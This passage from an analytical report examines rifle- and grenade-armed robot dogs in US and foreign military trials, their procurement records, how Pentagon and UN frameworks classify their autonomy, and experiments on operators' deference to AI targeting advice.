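The next Red Sands exercise, which began on September 7, 2025, was larger, with more than 300 personnel and 20 counter-drone systems. CENTCOM's *U.S., Saudis Lead Largest Counter-Drone Exercise in Middle East* (2025) lists many of the systems, from acoustic detectors to a shotgun shell with 720 tungsten pellets, but mentions no four-legged robot. The omission is limited evidence that none took part, because US Army Central had not counted the robot among the counter-drone systems in 2024, and a similar robot could have been left off the 2025 list for the same reason.

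As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public announcement of a 2026 Red Sands exercise and no official image of Lone Wolf on a Vision 60 from after September 2024. The Armaments Center has continued to work on armed ground robots. Soldier Systems' *Armaments Center Partners with Industry to Explore Concepts for Integrating Lethal Payloads* describes the center's part in delivering a Hunter WOLF to a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division for a technical demonstration. The Hunter WOLF, a wheeled vehicle made by HDT Robotics with a remotely operated machine gun, has no known connection with Lone Wolf.

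## Contracts and programme records after the trials

The 2024 trials of rifle-armed Vision 60s do not seem to have led to a purchase. As of early December 2026, there is no public report that any part of the US military has ordered the robot with a rifle for regular use. The nearest thing to an order is a $6.5 million research contract under a program called CODiAQ. It covers 14 Vision 60s for evaluation, armed with a grenade launcher or a shotgun rather than a rifle.

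### Four stages and their paperwork

A new weapon usually goes through four stages on its way to American troops, and each tends to leave different records.

| Stage | What happens | Usual public record |
|---|---|---|
| Research contract | The government pays a company to develop something and deliver prototypes | A call for proposals, sometimes an award notice |
| Evaluation | Testers or troops try the prototypes | Press statements and photographs; test reports mostly stay internal |
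| Formal requirement | A service states officially that it needs such equipment | Budget documents that ask for the money |
| Fielding | Units receive the equipment for operational use | Production contracts, announcements by units |

Programs can skip stages. For example, Special Operations Command has its own budget and buying authority, so it can buy a few units of something the Army has never formally requested.

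The terms in these records can mislead, especially "requirement". The Pentagon's Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate develops equipment for special operations and counterterrorism. In its 2022 call for research proposals, posted on a bidding site that still has its old initials, CTTSO, the directorate numbered each research need and called it a requirement. One was for a machine that cuts up DNA swabs. The directorate typically wanted a fixed price and a small batch of prototypes for operational testing, five in one case and at least ten in another. Neither the label nor the request for prototypes commits an armed service to buying the result.

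A production contract is a much firmer sign of adoption than a trial. The Marine Corps signed its first production contract for autonomous ground vehicles in June 2026, according to *Marine Corps inks first contract for autonomous ground vehicle production* (Williams, 2026). The contract was worth nearly $20 million, and the vehicles were for air defense.

### Special Operations Command's projects in May 2024

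On May 7, 2024, the day The War Zone published Eric Shell's account of MARSOC's robots, Special Operations Command disclosed at the same Tampa conference that it was exploring weapons on robot dogs. White quoted an official from the command's equipment office as saying it was monitoring "user feedback" on Innate-Stabilisation for Precision Engagement by Robots, as well as the Irregular Warfare directorate's efforts.

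The project's name suggests steadying a gun with the robot's body, which would matter a lot for a rifle. White's report doesn't identify a company, robot or gun. The feedback presumably came from people who had tried something, and MARSOC's Marines are an obvious guess, but no source connects them with it. An office can also monitor a project without funding it. Robot dogs were one idea in a portfolio that also included loitering munitions, which are small flying bombs that circle over an area before they attack.

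A command spokesperson gave White more detail about CODiAQ (Controller-Operated Direct Action Quadruped), confirming that the command was considering two weapons from Skyborne Technologies, a 40 mm grenade launcher called Havoc and a 12-gauge shotgun called Chaos. They were part of a "rapid" research contract. On May 22 the spokesperson added that the contract also supported the Marine Corps and the Army, which might mean that both services would receive robots or only that they would see the results.

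### CODiAQ's robot and weapons

Skyborne is from Brisbane, Australia, according to Defence Connect's *Skyborne Technologies unveils grenade launcher firing CODiAQ robotic system*. It launched CODiAQ on October 13, 2025, at the Washington show where Ghost had exhibited the SPUR four years earlier. The launch statement calls the robot only a quadruped, but Soldier Systems' *AUSA 25* (2025) identifies it as Ghost's Vision 60. This identification is reliable because Ghost staff had told the site about the project. CODiAQ therefore uses the same model of robot as the SPUR, SENTRY and Lone Wolf configurations, with different weapons and software.

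Havoc has five tubes and Chaos holds ten rounds. Both are meant partly for "ballistic breaching", or shooting a way through a door or other barrier. Skyborne Technologies' product page, *CODiAQ*, also lists hardened targets and enemy personnel. A soldier uses a rifle to hit one person, often from far away, but a grenade can wound everyone near where it lands, so its operator also needs to know who else is in the room.

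The whole system weighs 145 pounds (66 kg) with a loaded grenade launcher, 40 pounds more than the weight Steinberg gave for the robot. In 2021 Mizokami put the Vision 60's maximum load at 31 pounds. Either the robot has become stronger since then or the earlier limit was conservative.

According to Skyborne Technologies (2025), a single operator controls the system with a handheld remote and needs only a few days' training. Software on the system recognizes targets and, according to the product page, tracks them. In its launch statement, Skyborne adds that "the quadruped operates autonomously", which lets the operator concentrate on the mission. "Autonomously" probably refers to walking, since the sentence is about the quadruped and the product's name begins with "controller-operated". But Skyborne doesn't specify this, and it also advertises "rapidly engaging multiple targets" in the same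 statement.

The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reported that the design keeps a human in the control loop and does not allow the system to fire without an operator's command. This may well be right, since a system that could fire without that command would need senior approval at the Pentagon. But neither the launch statement nor the product page contains such an assurance.

### Progress since the launch

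In October 2025 Skyborne wrote that CODiAQ was "currently being rolled out" to US government partners "for deployment". But in a May 2026 announcement, which HeliOps published, the company described the system as only then moving from development into evaluation.

The announcement marked a limited safety release, a document that lets troops use equipment in trials under set conditions. Army testers had checked the system at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. The announcement doesn't give the conditions or any error rate for the target-recognition software.

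The $6.5 million contract pays for the 14 robots, 28 weapon payloads, training, and two years of maintenance and support. Vision 60s sell for more than $165,000 each, according to the Reuters investigation *How US military funding propelled China’s robot dogs* (Martina, 2026). At that price, the robots would account for about $2.3 million, a little over a third of the total. The announcement doesn't date the award, so it is unclear whether this is the contract Special Operations Command mentioned in 2024 or a later one. In either case, the project, which was described as rapid, took two years to get from its first public mention to a safety release.

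Michael Trexler, the government's program manager, said in the announcement that delivery and live-fire training would take place in October 2026. As of early December, there is no public report of either. Both may have happened on schedule, since the government does not have to announce them.

The announcement called the planned delivery a "total package fielding event", a military logistics term for handing over equipment together with its spare parts, tools and training. The term sounds like adoption, but these robots are to go to several special operations units and a foreign ally for evaluation. Skyborne Technologies' *CODiAQ with Modular Weapon Payload*, a captioned photograph, also mentions the ally without naming it.

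In November 2026 the Pentagon cleared another Skyborne weapon, a shotgun-armed flying drone called the Cerberus MI, for federal buyers (Udinmwen, 2026, *US military opens door to shotgun-bearing Australian Cerberus MI attack drone*). The clearance doesn't cover CODiAQ, though Skyborne plans to make the two systems work together.

### The missing requirement

Gavin Kenneally told Roaten in December 2025 that the US military still had no requirement for Q-UGVs. His statement is credible because a company selling robots has little reason to understate demand for them. Kenneally also expected new funding in 2026 for a contract with DEVCOM, the Army command that developed and tested Lone Wolf. As of early December 2026, there is no public report of such a contract.

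It might have had nothing to do with guns. Besides the Armaments Center, DEVCOM includes the Army Research Laboratory, which funded some of the legged-robot research at Penn that Kenneally turned into a business. In the same interview, he promoted the robot's door-opening arm, which would let it enter a room before soldiers. "Let the robot get shot at," he said. Ghost had developed the arm with feedback from the Army, Marine Corps and Air Force, and had sold some to customers it didn't name.

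Martina reported that Ghost had shipped about 1,000 Vision 60s, mostly to military and government customers for surveillance and search. Ghost Robotics (2025) lists the Marine Corps, Army and Air Force among its users. Neither source gives a separate figure for armed robots, and a service that owns Vision 60s may never have armed one. The 14 robots for CODiAQ would be about 1.4 percent of the 1,000 shipped.

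Martina also wrote in August 2026 that walking robots were not yet widely used on battlefields. According to Croxton (2026), the Pentagon was only beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots of any kind. Many American models were more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine was buying, and a $165,000 robot is expensive to expose to enemy fire.

### Reported armed use outside the United States

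The US Army took its own armed Vision 60 to Saudi Arabia in 2024. The evidence that anyone else has fired a rifle from one is much weaker and comes mainly from a 2023 Israeli television segment. 34th Street Magazine described the segment in a single sentence in April 2026, first placing Vision 60s in the Gaza Strip and then describing footage of them firing assault rifles into the distance.

The article doesn't identify the channel, the month, the place or the people operating the robots, though most readers would conclude that the shooting happened in Gaza. The segment could have shown an army trial or a company's demonstration at a firing range, possibly before the war began that October. Shooting into the distance sounds more like a range than a battle. Billy Penn had found no reports of armed Vision 60s in Gaza by spring 2024.

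The magazine also misreported Pentagon policy and Daniel Koditschek's letter, so its description of the footage is not sufficient evidence by itself. The broadcast could show whether the robot was a Vision 60 and whether it fired live rounds. It would be less useful for judging whether a person chose each target, since a remote operator could be off camera.

According to the same article, Israeli Vision 60s have since carried Rooster drones, which the drone's manufacturer has more recently marketed for "surgical strikes inside buildings". The article doesn't establish that any Rooster on a Vision 60 carried explosives. If one did, the robot delivering it would be an armed robot for most purposes, even without a mounted gun.

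Chinese state television has broadcast a modified Unitree B1 firing a mounted assault rifle, Martina reported, and another Chinese company's "Robot Wolf" machines appeared in coverage of mock beach landings. The footage is evidence of Chinese interest in armed quadrupeds, but it does not show who uses the Vision 60, which is a different robot.

### Gaps in the public record

The Pentagon announces contracts worth $7.5 million or more every day, and ClearanceJobs republishes the notices in *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*. A typical entry in *Contracts for Feb. 20, 2026* (2026), from the U.S. Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name), gives the contractor, the sum, the place of work, the completion date and the office in charge. Such an entry would show a big order for armed robots, but probably not how much of the targeting their software does.

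CODiAQ falls below the $7.5 million threshold. Its price and the number of robots are public because Skyborne published them, and Militarnyi's *U.S. Special Operations Forces to Test CODiAQ Assault Robot Dog* also attributes its figures to the company. The military could buy 45 Vision 60s at $165,000 each in one contract and stay below the threshold.

A search under the wrong company name can also miss a purchase. The CODiAQ contract is with Skyborne, so its records need not mention Ghost, and a unit that already owned unarmed Vision 60s could buy guns for them from a third company. The money may also come from outside the command that uses the robots. The Pentagon's civilian office for special operations and low-intensity conflict funds CODiAQ, so a search of only Special Operations Command's own accounts might miss it. Some special operations purchases are also secret and would not appear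 in open records.

Small purchases sometimes appear in public records. The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives invited offers for legged robots in a public notice (ATF, 2024). Procurement records show that in September 2023 the Army obtained a waiver from rules favoring American products so that it could buy two Unitree robots, but Martina could not establish whether it bought them. A notice or waiver shows that an agency wanted to buy something but does not confirm a sale.

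The lack of any known order is therefore fairly strong evidence against a large one, which would have involved contracts well above the threshold and been hard to keep secret for two years, but weak evidence against an order for a dozen robots for a special operations unit. MARSOC's two Vision 60s would have cost roughly $330,000 at the 2026 price, excluding the guns, and the public learned of them because a salesman talked to reporters at a conference.

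## What the operator and the machine did in each configuration

SPUR, SENTRY and the Lone Wolf turret all put a rifle on the same model of robot, but they differ in how much the software does between detecting something and shooting at it. The table splits that work into nine functions and shows whether a person or the machine performed each one. The brackets show whether a maker, a military body or an image supports the entry.

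| Function | SPUR (2021) | SENTRY (2024) | Lone Wolf turret (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Person, with machine help around obstacles and between waypoints (maker) | Not known | Not known |
| Searching | Person (maker) | Machine (maker) | Not known |
| Detecting | Person (maker) | Machine (maker) | Not known; "artificial intelligence-enabled" (military caption) is too vague to settle it |
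| Tracking | Person (maker) | Machine (maker) | Not known; same caption |
| Aiming | Person (maker) | Probably machine (maker) | Not known; people hold tablets nearby (image) |
| Choosing the target | Person (maker) | Person, from what the software offers (maker) | Not known |
| Approving fire | Person (maker) | Person (maker) | Not known |
| Firing | Person, by remote command (maker) | Not known whether the operator or the software times the shot | Not known who fired; the gun "engaged" static targets (military) |
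| Making safe | Person, by remote command (maker) | Not known | Not known |

The 15 entries that name a person or the machine are based only on makers' statements. No military body has published whether a person or the machine searched, aimed or chose the target on any of these robots. The SENTRY column therefore describes the product Onyx was selling, and MARSOC may have used it differently.

The SPUR column's entries for searching, detecting and tracking are less certain than they look. They rest on Ghost and SWORD's general statement that the rifle had no autonomy, since the companies did not address each function separately. The aiming entry needs a qualification, because SWORD Defense wrote that it had picked the Vision 60 partly for its "enhanced adaptive articulation for stable targeting". If the legs shift to keep the barrel steady, the machine does a little of the aiming, but it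 holds the barrel where the operator pointed it and does not find the target.

The blanks in the Lone Wolf column are not evidence of manual control or of autonomy.

### Four stages of automation

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens offered a way to describe such mixtures in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They wrote for designers deciding what to automate, and took many of their examples from air traffic control. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can decide how much to automate each stage independently of the others.

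The scale for the choosing stage has ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

As its makers described it, the SPUR had a low level of automation at all four stages. Its cameras acquired images only of what the operator pointed them at. The "adaptive reticle" may have done some analysis, such as correcting for distance. The operator made the decisions (level 1), and a mechanism pulled the trigger only on command.

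SENTRY is highly automated in acquiring information. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used military radar that locks on to detected targets as an example of automation at this stage, and SENTRY's cameras do much the same. Its software also does some of the analysis by classifying what the cameras detect and estimating the distance. Much of the action is probably automated too, since the gun seems to follow the target by itself.

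The choosing stage is harder to place, but level 5 seems fairer for SENTRY than a lower level. Level 5 applies if an alert amounts to a suggestion to shoot, and by the time of the alert the gun is probably pointing at the person and the operator only has to approve. One could argue for a lower level because telling the operator that somebody is in a tunnel isn't advice to kill that person.

Lone Wolf cannot yet be placed on the scale. If the robot was running the tracking software that Vazquez described, it did part of the target acquisition, but anything more about Lone Wolf would be a guess.

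The Pentagon calls both a homing missile and SENTRY "semi-autonomous", although the operator's role differs. A pilot who fires a homing missile at a chosen aircraft has found, judged and chosen the target, and the missile then acts alone. With SENTRY, the machine does most of the finding and a person steps in to choose the target. An article in The Conversation also called the SPUR robot semi-autonomous, but correctly said that its rifle had no autonomy.

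*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, recommends that anyone using such terms specify which functions are autonomous, how far the autonomy extends, and how the limits work in practice. Onyx has published enough to name SENTRY's autonomous functions but not to show how their limits work.

The four-stage scale also has a weakness, because Level 5 covers both an operator who studies a clear picture for a minute and one who has two seconds to look at a gray blur.

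### SENTRY under the Pentagon's definitions

Directive 3000.09 classifies a weapon by who selects the target, and by Onyx's account SENTRY is semi-autonomous. But Altman and Parken wrote in press coverage that the robots can "autonomously select potential targets" before a person engages them, which seems to contradict that classification. If the software selects the target and the operator only approves it, SENTRY appears to be neither autonomous, because it can't engage by itself, nor semi-autonomous, because no operator has selected the target.

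But in the Pentagon's terms, what Altman and Parken called selecting is cueing, which a semi-autonomous weapon may do. The operator selects the target by approving it.

SENTRY would move to another class if it fired at a target that no person had selected, but not if the software timed the shot or ranked several people for the operator to choose from.

It is less clear when approving a group counts as selecting it. According to Just Security, the Pentagon describes a specific target group as a "discrete group of potential targets", but it is unclear how the department interprets this phrase. An operator who approved the four men standing at a tunnel mouth would probably have selected a group, but one who approved anyone who later came out of the tunnel would not, because nobody had picked those people.

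If SENTRY fired at whatever it detected unless the operator stopped it in time, it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which corresponds to level 6 on the scale. If the operator had no chance to intervene, it would be fully autonomous. The gun, mount and cameras could look the same in all these versions.

US policy would allow the change, subject to senior review, because the directive does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz notes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025).

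The official definition of an autonomous weapon, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon system* (2023), covers any weapon that "can" select and engage targets by itself, whether or not its users are authorized to let it. Just Security would class a gun with an autonomous mode as semi-autonomous if its users had orders not to switch that mode on. The official wording is the safer guide here, because such a gun would need senior review with or without those orders.

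The SPUR's operator selected every target. That makes the SPUR semi-autonomous if the term includes plain remote control, as Human Rights Watch interpreted it in 2023. Otherwise it is neither semi-autonomous nor autonomous. The published evidence is not enough to classify Lone Wolf. Someone must have set up the static targets in Saudi Arabia, but that doesn't show that a person selected them for the gun.

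### Human control in the United Nations talks

Governments have been discussing a different test in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On September 4, 2026, a group of government experts adopted a final report by consensus. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report characterizes lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

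None of this is binding. In November, the treaty's review conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

*CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), the experts' draft of December 2025, concerned weapons that identify, select and engage a target without a person's intervention. Neither the SPUR nor SENTRY, as their makers described them, is such a weapon. The final report would have to characterize these weapons much more broadly to cover a gun that needs an operator's approval to fire.

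The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, offers more useful reasoning for judging these robots. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), its delegate told the experts that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, so they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The delegate said the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

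A weapon can do well on the Pentagon's test and badly on the ICRC's. The SPUR's operator had complete control of the rifle. But if the published camera figures are right, the operator could not have told who the bullet would hit at long range in the dark, and so would not have controlled its effects. Conversely, a gun that shot at incoming drones over an empty desert might satisfy the ICRC even if no person had selected its targets.

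SENTRY's operator can restrict the arc that the gun covers and, if each approval applies to one target, the number of people it attacks. The ICRC wants limits of this kind to be compulsory for autonomous weapons, including limits on the type of target and the number of engagements.

The effects are harder to anticipate because they depend on how often the software is wrong. In its working paper for the final session, the ICRC (2026) supported draft requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Without published test results, outsiders can't judge whether SENTRY's software would meet these requirements.

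Delegates also argued about the word order in "human judgement and control", the phrase used in earlier drafts. Israel objected that people might read it as ongoing human control while the weapon operates, and supported "control and human judgment" instead. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. The final report kept the new order. Turkey then said for the record, in another United Nations transcript, that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

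Bangladesh had the opposite worry, that human involvement would become "merely remote or procedural", since the draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". A SENTRY operator who approves alerts from another continent could fit that description, though not because of distance alone. A remote operator with a good picture of the scene and enough time may judge better than a frightened soldier in the tunnel.

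Some governments were dissatisfied with the result. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch named Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text.

The ICRC wants a future treaty to go further than the draft. In its summary of the working paper, it recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, which would exclude a house that fighters are using. A SENTRY that fired at people by itself would break that ban, but senior officials could approve it under current US policy.

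### When the radio link drops after approval

The SPUR, as SWORD described it, hardly raises the problem of a robot losing its radio link after an operator approves a target but before the gun fires. Its operator fires by sending a command, and the gun does not fire if that command never arrives.

With SENTRY, the effect of a lost link depends on how long an approval lasts. If the gun fires the instant the operator approves, the link has almost no time to fail before the shot. If the software waits for a clear shot, or keeps firing until the target falls, the gun could fire on that approval after the operator has lost sight of the scene.

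The Pentagon could still classify a gun that did this as semi-autonomous, as it does homing missiles. Even the Pentagon's 2012 rule on lost communications would have let the gun finish attacking a target the operator had already approved.

A stricter proposal in Geneva, apparently Ireland's, would have required people to keep "the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the system operates. A gun that fired after losing contact with its operator would not meet that requirement. Singapore's delegate objected that constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy and is impossible in air defense, where threats arrive within seconds. This objection is weaker for a robot searching a tunnel, because the gun can often wait until the link returns, but stronger if Marines are under fire beside the robot.

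Settling the case requires knowing how long an approval stays valid and whether the gun holds its fire, finishes the engagement or makes itself safe when it loses the signal. Onyx has not published either detail for SENTRY, nor has the Army for Lone Wolf.

### When the target moves behind a bystander

This time the link holds, but the man the operator has approved as a target steps behind a woman walking past. A SPUR operator would see this on the video after a slight delay and could hold fire. A SENTRY operator has already approved the target, so the result depends partly on the tracking software.

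Such software can lose a target when something blocks its view, then resume tracking the wrong object. If it resumed on the woman, the gun would be aimed at her even though the approval was for someone else.

A semi-autonomous gun that shoots the wrong person by accident remains in that class, because the definition depends on what the weapon is "intended" to engage. The definition classifies designs and does not guarantee the result of a particular shot.

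In Geneva, the United Kingdom's delegate cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to weigh the expected effects of an attack against its military advantage. The article also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military has its own rules on precautions in attack. An operator can follow a rule to cancel or suspend an attack only if they can withdraw an approval and have enough time to do so.

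The SENTRY software recognizes people, so in principle it could detect that somebody else had entered the line of fire and hold the shot. Neither Onyx nor OKSI seems to advertise such a feature.

This case depends on whether the operator can cancel an approval, whether it lapses when the tracker loses its target, and how much time passes between the approval and the shot. Tests would also need to measure how often the tracker switches from one person to another in a crowd, which a test against static targets, like the Army's in Saudi Arabia, can't do.

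### When the software flags one target and misses another

SENTRY might scan a tunnel junction where two men are standing, flag the one holding a length of pipe, and miss the one with a rifle. The operator can decline to shoot the man with the pipe, but the software has drawn attention to the wrong man, and the Marines behind the robot may walk into the other man's fire.

The operator formally made the choice, but the software strongly influenced it by determining which man the operator considered first, and perhaps which man the operator considered at all. The SPUR's operator could also have overlooked the rifleman, but would have known that no software was searching.

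How much this matters depends on what the operator's screen shows. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished highlighting, which marks some information and leaves the rest visible, from filtering, which shows the operator only selected items. The operator can still find the second man if SENTRY draws a box on the full video, but not if it sends only a close-up of the first. It is unclear from Onyx's descriptions of the alert which of these SENTRY does.

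Even good software would fairly often miss someone in a group. Suppose it had a hypothetical 95 percent chance of detecting each person in view, independently of the others. With five people, the chance of missing at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. In a real tunnel the misses would probably not be independent, since dust or darkness that hides one person tends to hide the rest.

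All of this fits the Pentagon's definition, which sets no limit on how many people the software may miss. The ICRC's test is harder to meet, because an operator who doesn't know that a second person is present can't anticipate what a shot will do to that person, who could as easily be a child as a gunman.

Deciding the case would require a recording of the operator's screen and the software's miss rate for people who are partly hidden or in poor light. It would also matter whether the operator can aim at something the software has not flagged, which SENTRY's active-control option probably allows. But the operator would first have to look past the man in the box, and only experiments can show how readily people do that.

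## Experiments on people who approve a machine's choice

With SENTRY, software finds a target and a person approves or rejects it. The person's control depends on how often they would notice that the software was wrong. Researchers have measured this with other machines.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence points against it. It can lead an operator to approve a shot at the wrong man because the software flagged him (an error of commission), or to overlook a gunman because the software didn't flag him (an error of omission). The opposite fault, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

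Both faults have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification of aircraft helped cause two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) adds that the established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

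### Advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, but randomized whether the advice was right.

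Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 19 percent among people who had heard least about AI. It peaked at 29 percent among those with moderate familiarity, then fell to 22 percent among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do.

But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. On average, participants had identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own judgment. Those who got all five right switched on the AI's advice less often, 18 percent of the time compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right.

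Some participants also used the advice well. Among people with low practice scores, about half of the switches made by those with little background in AI were corrections, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with a lot. Since the advice was no better than a coin toss, the second group must have been fairly good at telling when to take it.

Participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to follow the AI in the harder rounds. This is the study's only evidence on time pressure, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so haste, a poor view and boredom could each have contributed.

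### Cadets and soldiers

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI, and attitudes toward it.

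The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' lower error rate suggests training could reduce automation bias. It may, but the study didn't give some people training and withhold it from others. West Point selects its students, and they took the test three years after the civilians, by which time many more people had used AI tools. Either difference could help explain why the cadets made fewer errors.

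The paper also reports, probably misleadingly, that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust far more common than overtrust. The cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier trials. It should have been right in about half of them, or 258, yet the paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice. Since the cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, most of these "rejections" probably came from cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

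*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, provides better evidence of distrust. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments that tested a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the AI. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The study found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on one experiment.

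This is evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But it compares trust in two advisers, and an operator can trust the AI less than a human and still trust it too much. Suppose a soldier approved 60 percent of the human's targets and 50 percent of the AI's, when only 10 percent of either were lawful. The soldier would show algorithm aversion but still approve many unlawful strikes. Similarly, more detail makes both good and bad advice more persuasive unless it helps people tell them apart. According to the abstract, participants' evaluations were more thoughtful with the added explanations, which suggests that the detail did help somewhat.

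### Decisions to shoot

Civilian participants in a simulated drone war deferred to the machine much more. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave a random opinion, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

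The robot told all participants that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with their identification, they reversed it in 58.3 percent of cases in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and in 67.3 percent of cases in an online version with 423. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent online, which is worse than chance.

The machine's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their minds in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a humanlike robot that used gestures and facial expressions, and in 65.1 percent of disagreements with a machine that showed its answer in a text box, as a weapon's screen might. They were somewhat more reluctant to abandon a judgment that the image showed civilians than one that it showed enemies, so they seem to have taken the simulated killing seriously.

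The design made deference likely because the symbol had vanished and participants with a hazy memory of it couldn't check by looking longer at the image. Those who deferred to the robot had rated their confidence at about 49 percent beforehand, compared with 66 percent for those who kept their original answer. Holbrook and colleagues state that the task doesn't resemble real military procedure.

An Australian experiment comes closest to the job of an armed robot's operator. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remote weapon covering a reconnaissance team 500 meters away. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and could aim and fire with a mouse. In every clip a stranger appeared with a gun, a camera or a phone. Only some clips had labels like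 those of target-recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong. The trainees were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly. Video quality probably mattered more. The first group, with clear video, was right 77.6 percent of the time, and a second group, with darker and blurrier video, was right 69.4 percent. The trainees were very confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones, and the group with the worse video was more confident.

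An unusually shaped camera caused many of the mistakes. The paper's statistical model implies that when a stranger in military clothing held the camera and the labels on the screen were wrong, about two-thirds of trainees with clear video and about four-fifths of those with blurred video shot the stranger.

The paper nevertheless describes the trainees as hesitant to shoot. It reports that with clear video they were right 96.1 percent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 percent of the time when they should have shot. Those numbers don't fit the results for the camera. They make more sense as the percentages of decisions to hold fire and decisions to shoot, respectively, that were right. On that reading, nearly a third of the shots were at someone harmless, and the trainees were too quick to fire.

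The finding about labels is also weaker than it sounds. In one set of blurred clips, the estimated rate of correct decisions was 87 percent with wrong labels and 70 percent with no labels. Wrong labels are unlikely to help that much, so the gap may well be noise, but an experiment that can't distinguish a 17-point gap from chance could miss a fairly large effect. The trainees also knew that the labels could be wrong, and many said they stopped trusting them after the first mistake. In a shorter article on the same experiment, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that ignoring useful labels may be a lasting problem too.

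### From the laboratory to an armed robot

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Holbrook's participants could not check the machine's answer and usually gave in to it, while the Australian trainees had the stranger in front of them for 20 seconds and mostly went by what they saw. An operator with time to study a sharp daylight picture is closer to the trainees, and one who gets a brief thermal image of a figure at the end of a tunnel is closer to Holbrook's participants.

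Nobody seems to have published an experiment with SENTRY, Lone Wolf or their operators, so the studies show a risk rather than a measured failure of either weapon.

Real operators might do better than the participants because they would have more training on the equipment and would take a real death more seriously than a simulated one. But they might also do worse. The AI in the aircraft studies was wrong half the time, and a system that inaccurate would never be fielded, but more accurate software can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A Marine who has seen 200 correct alerts may check the next one less closely than a cadet who expects to be tricked.

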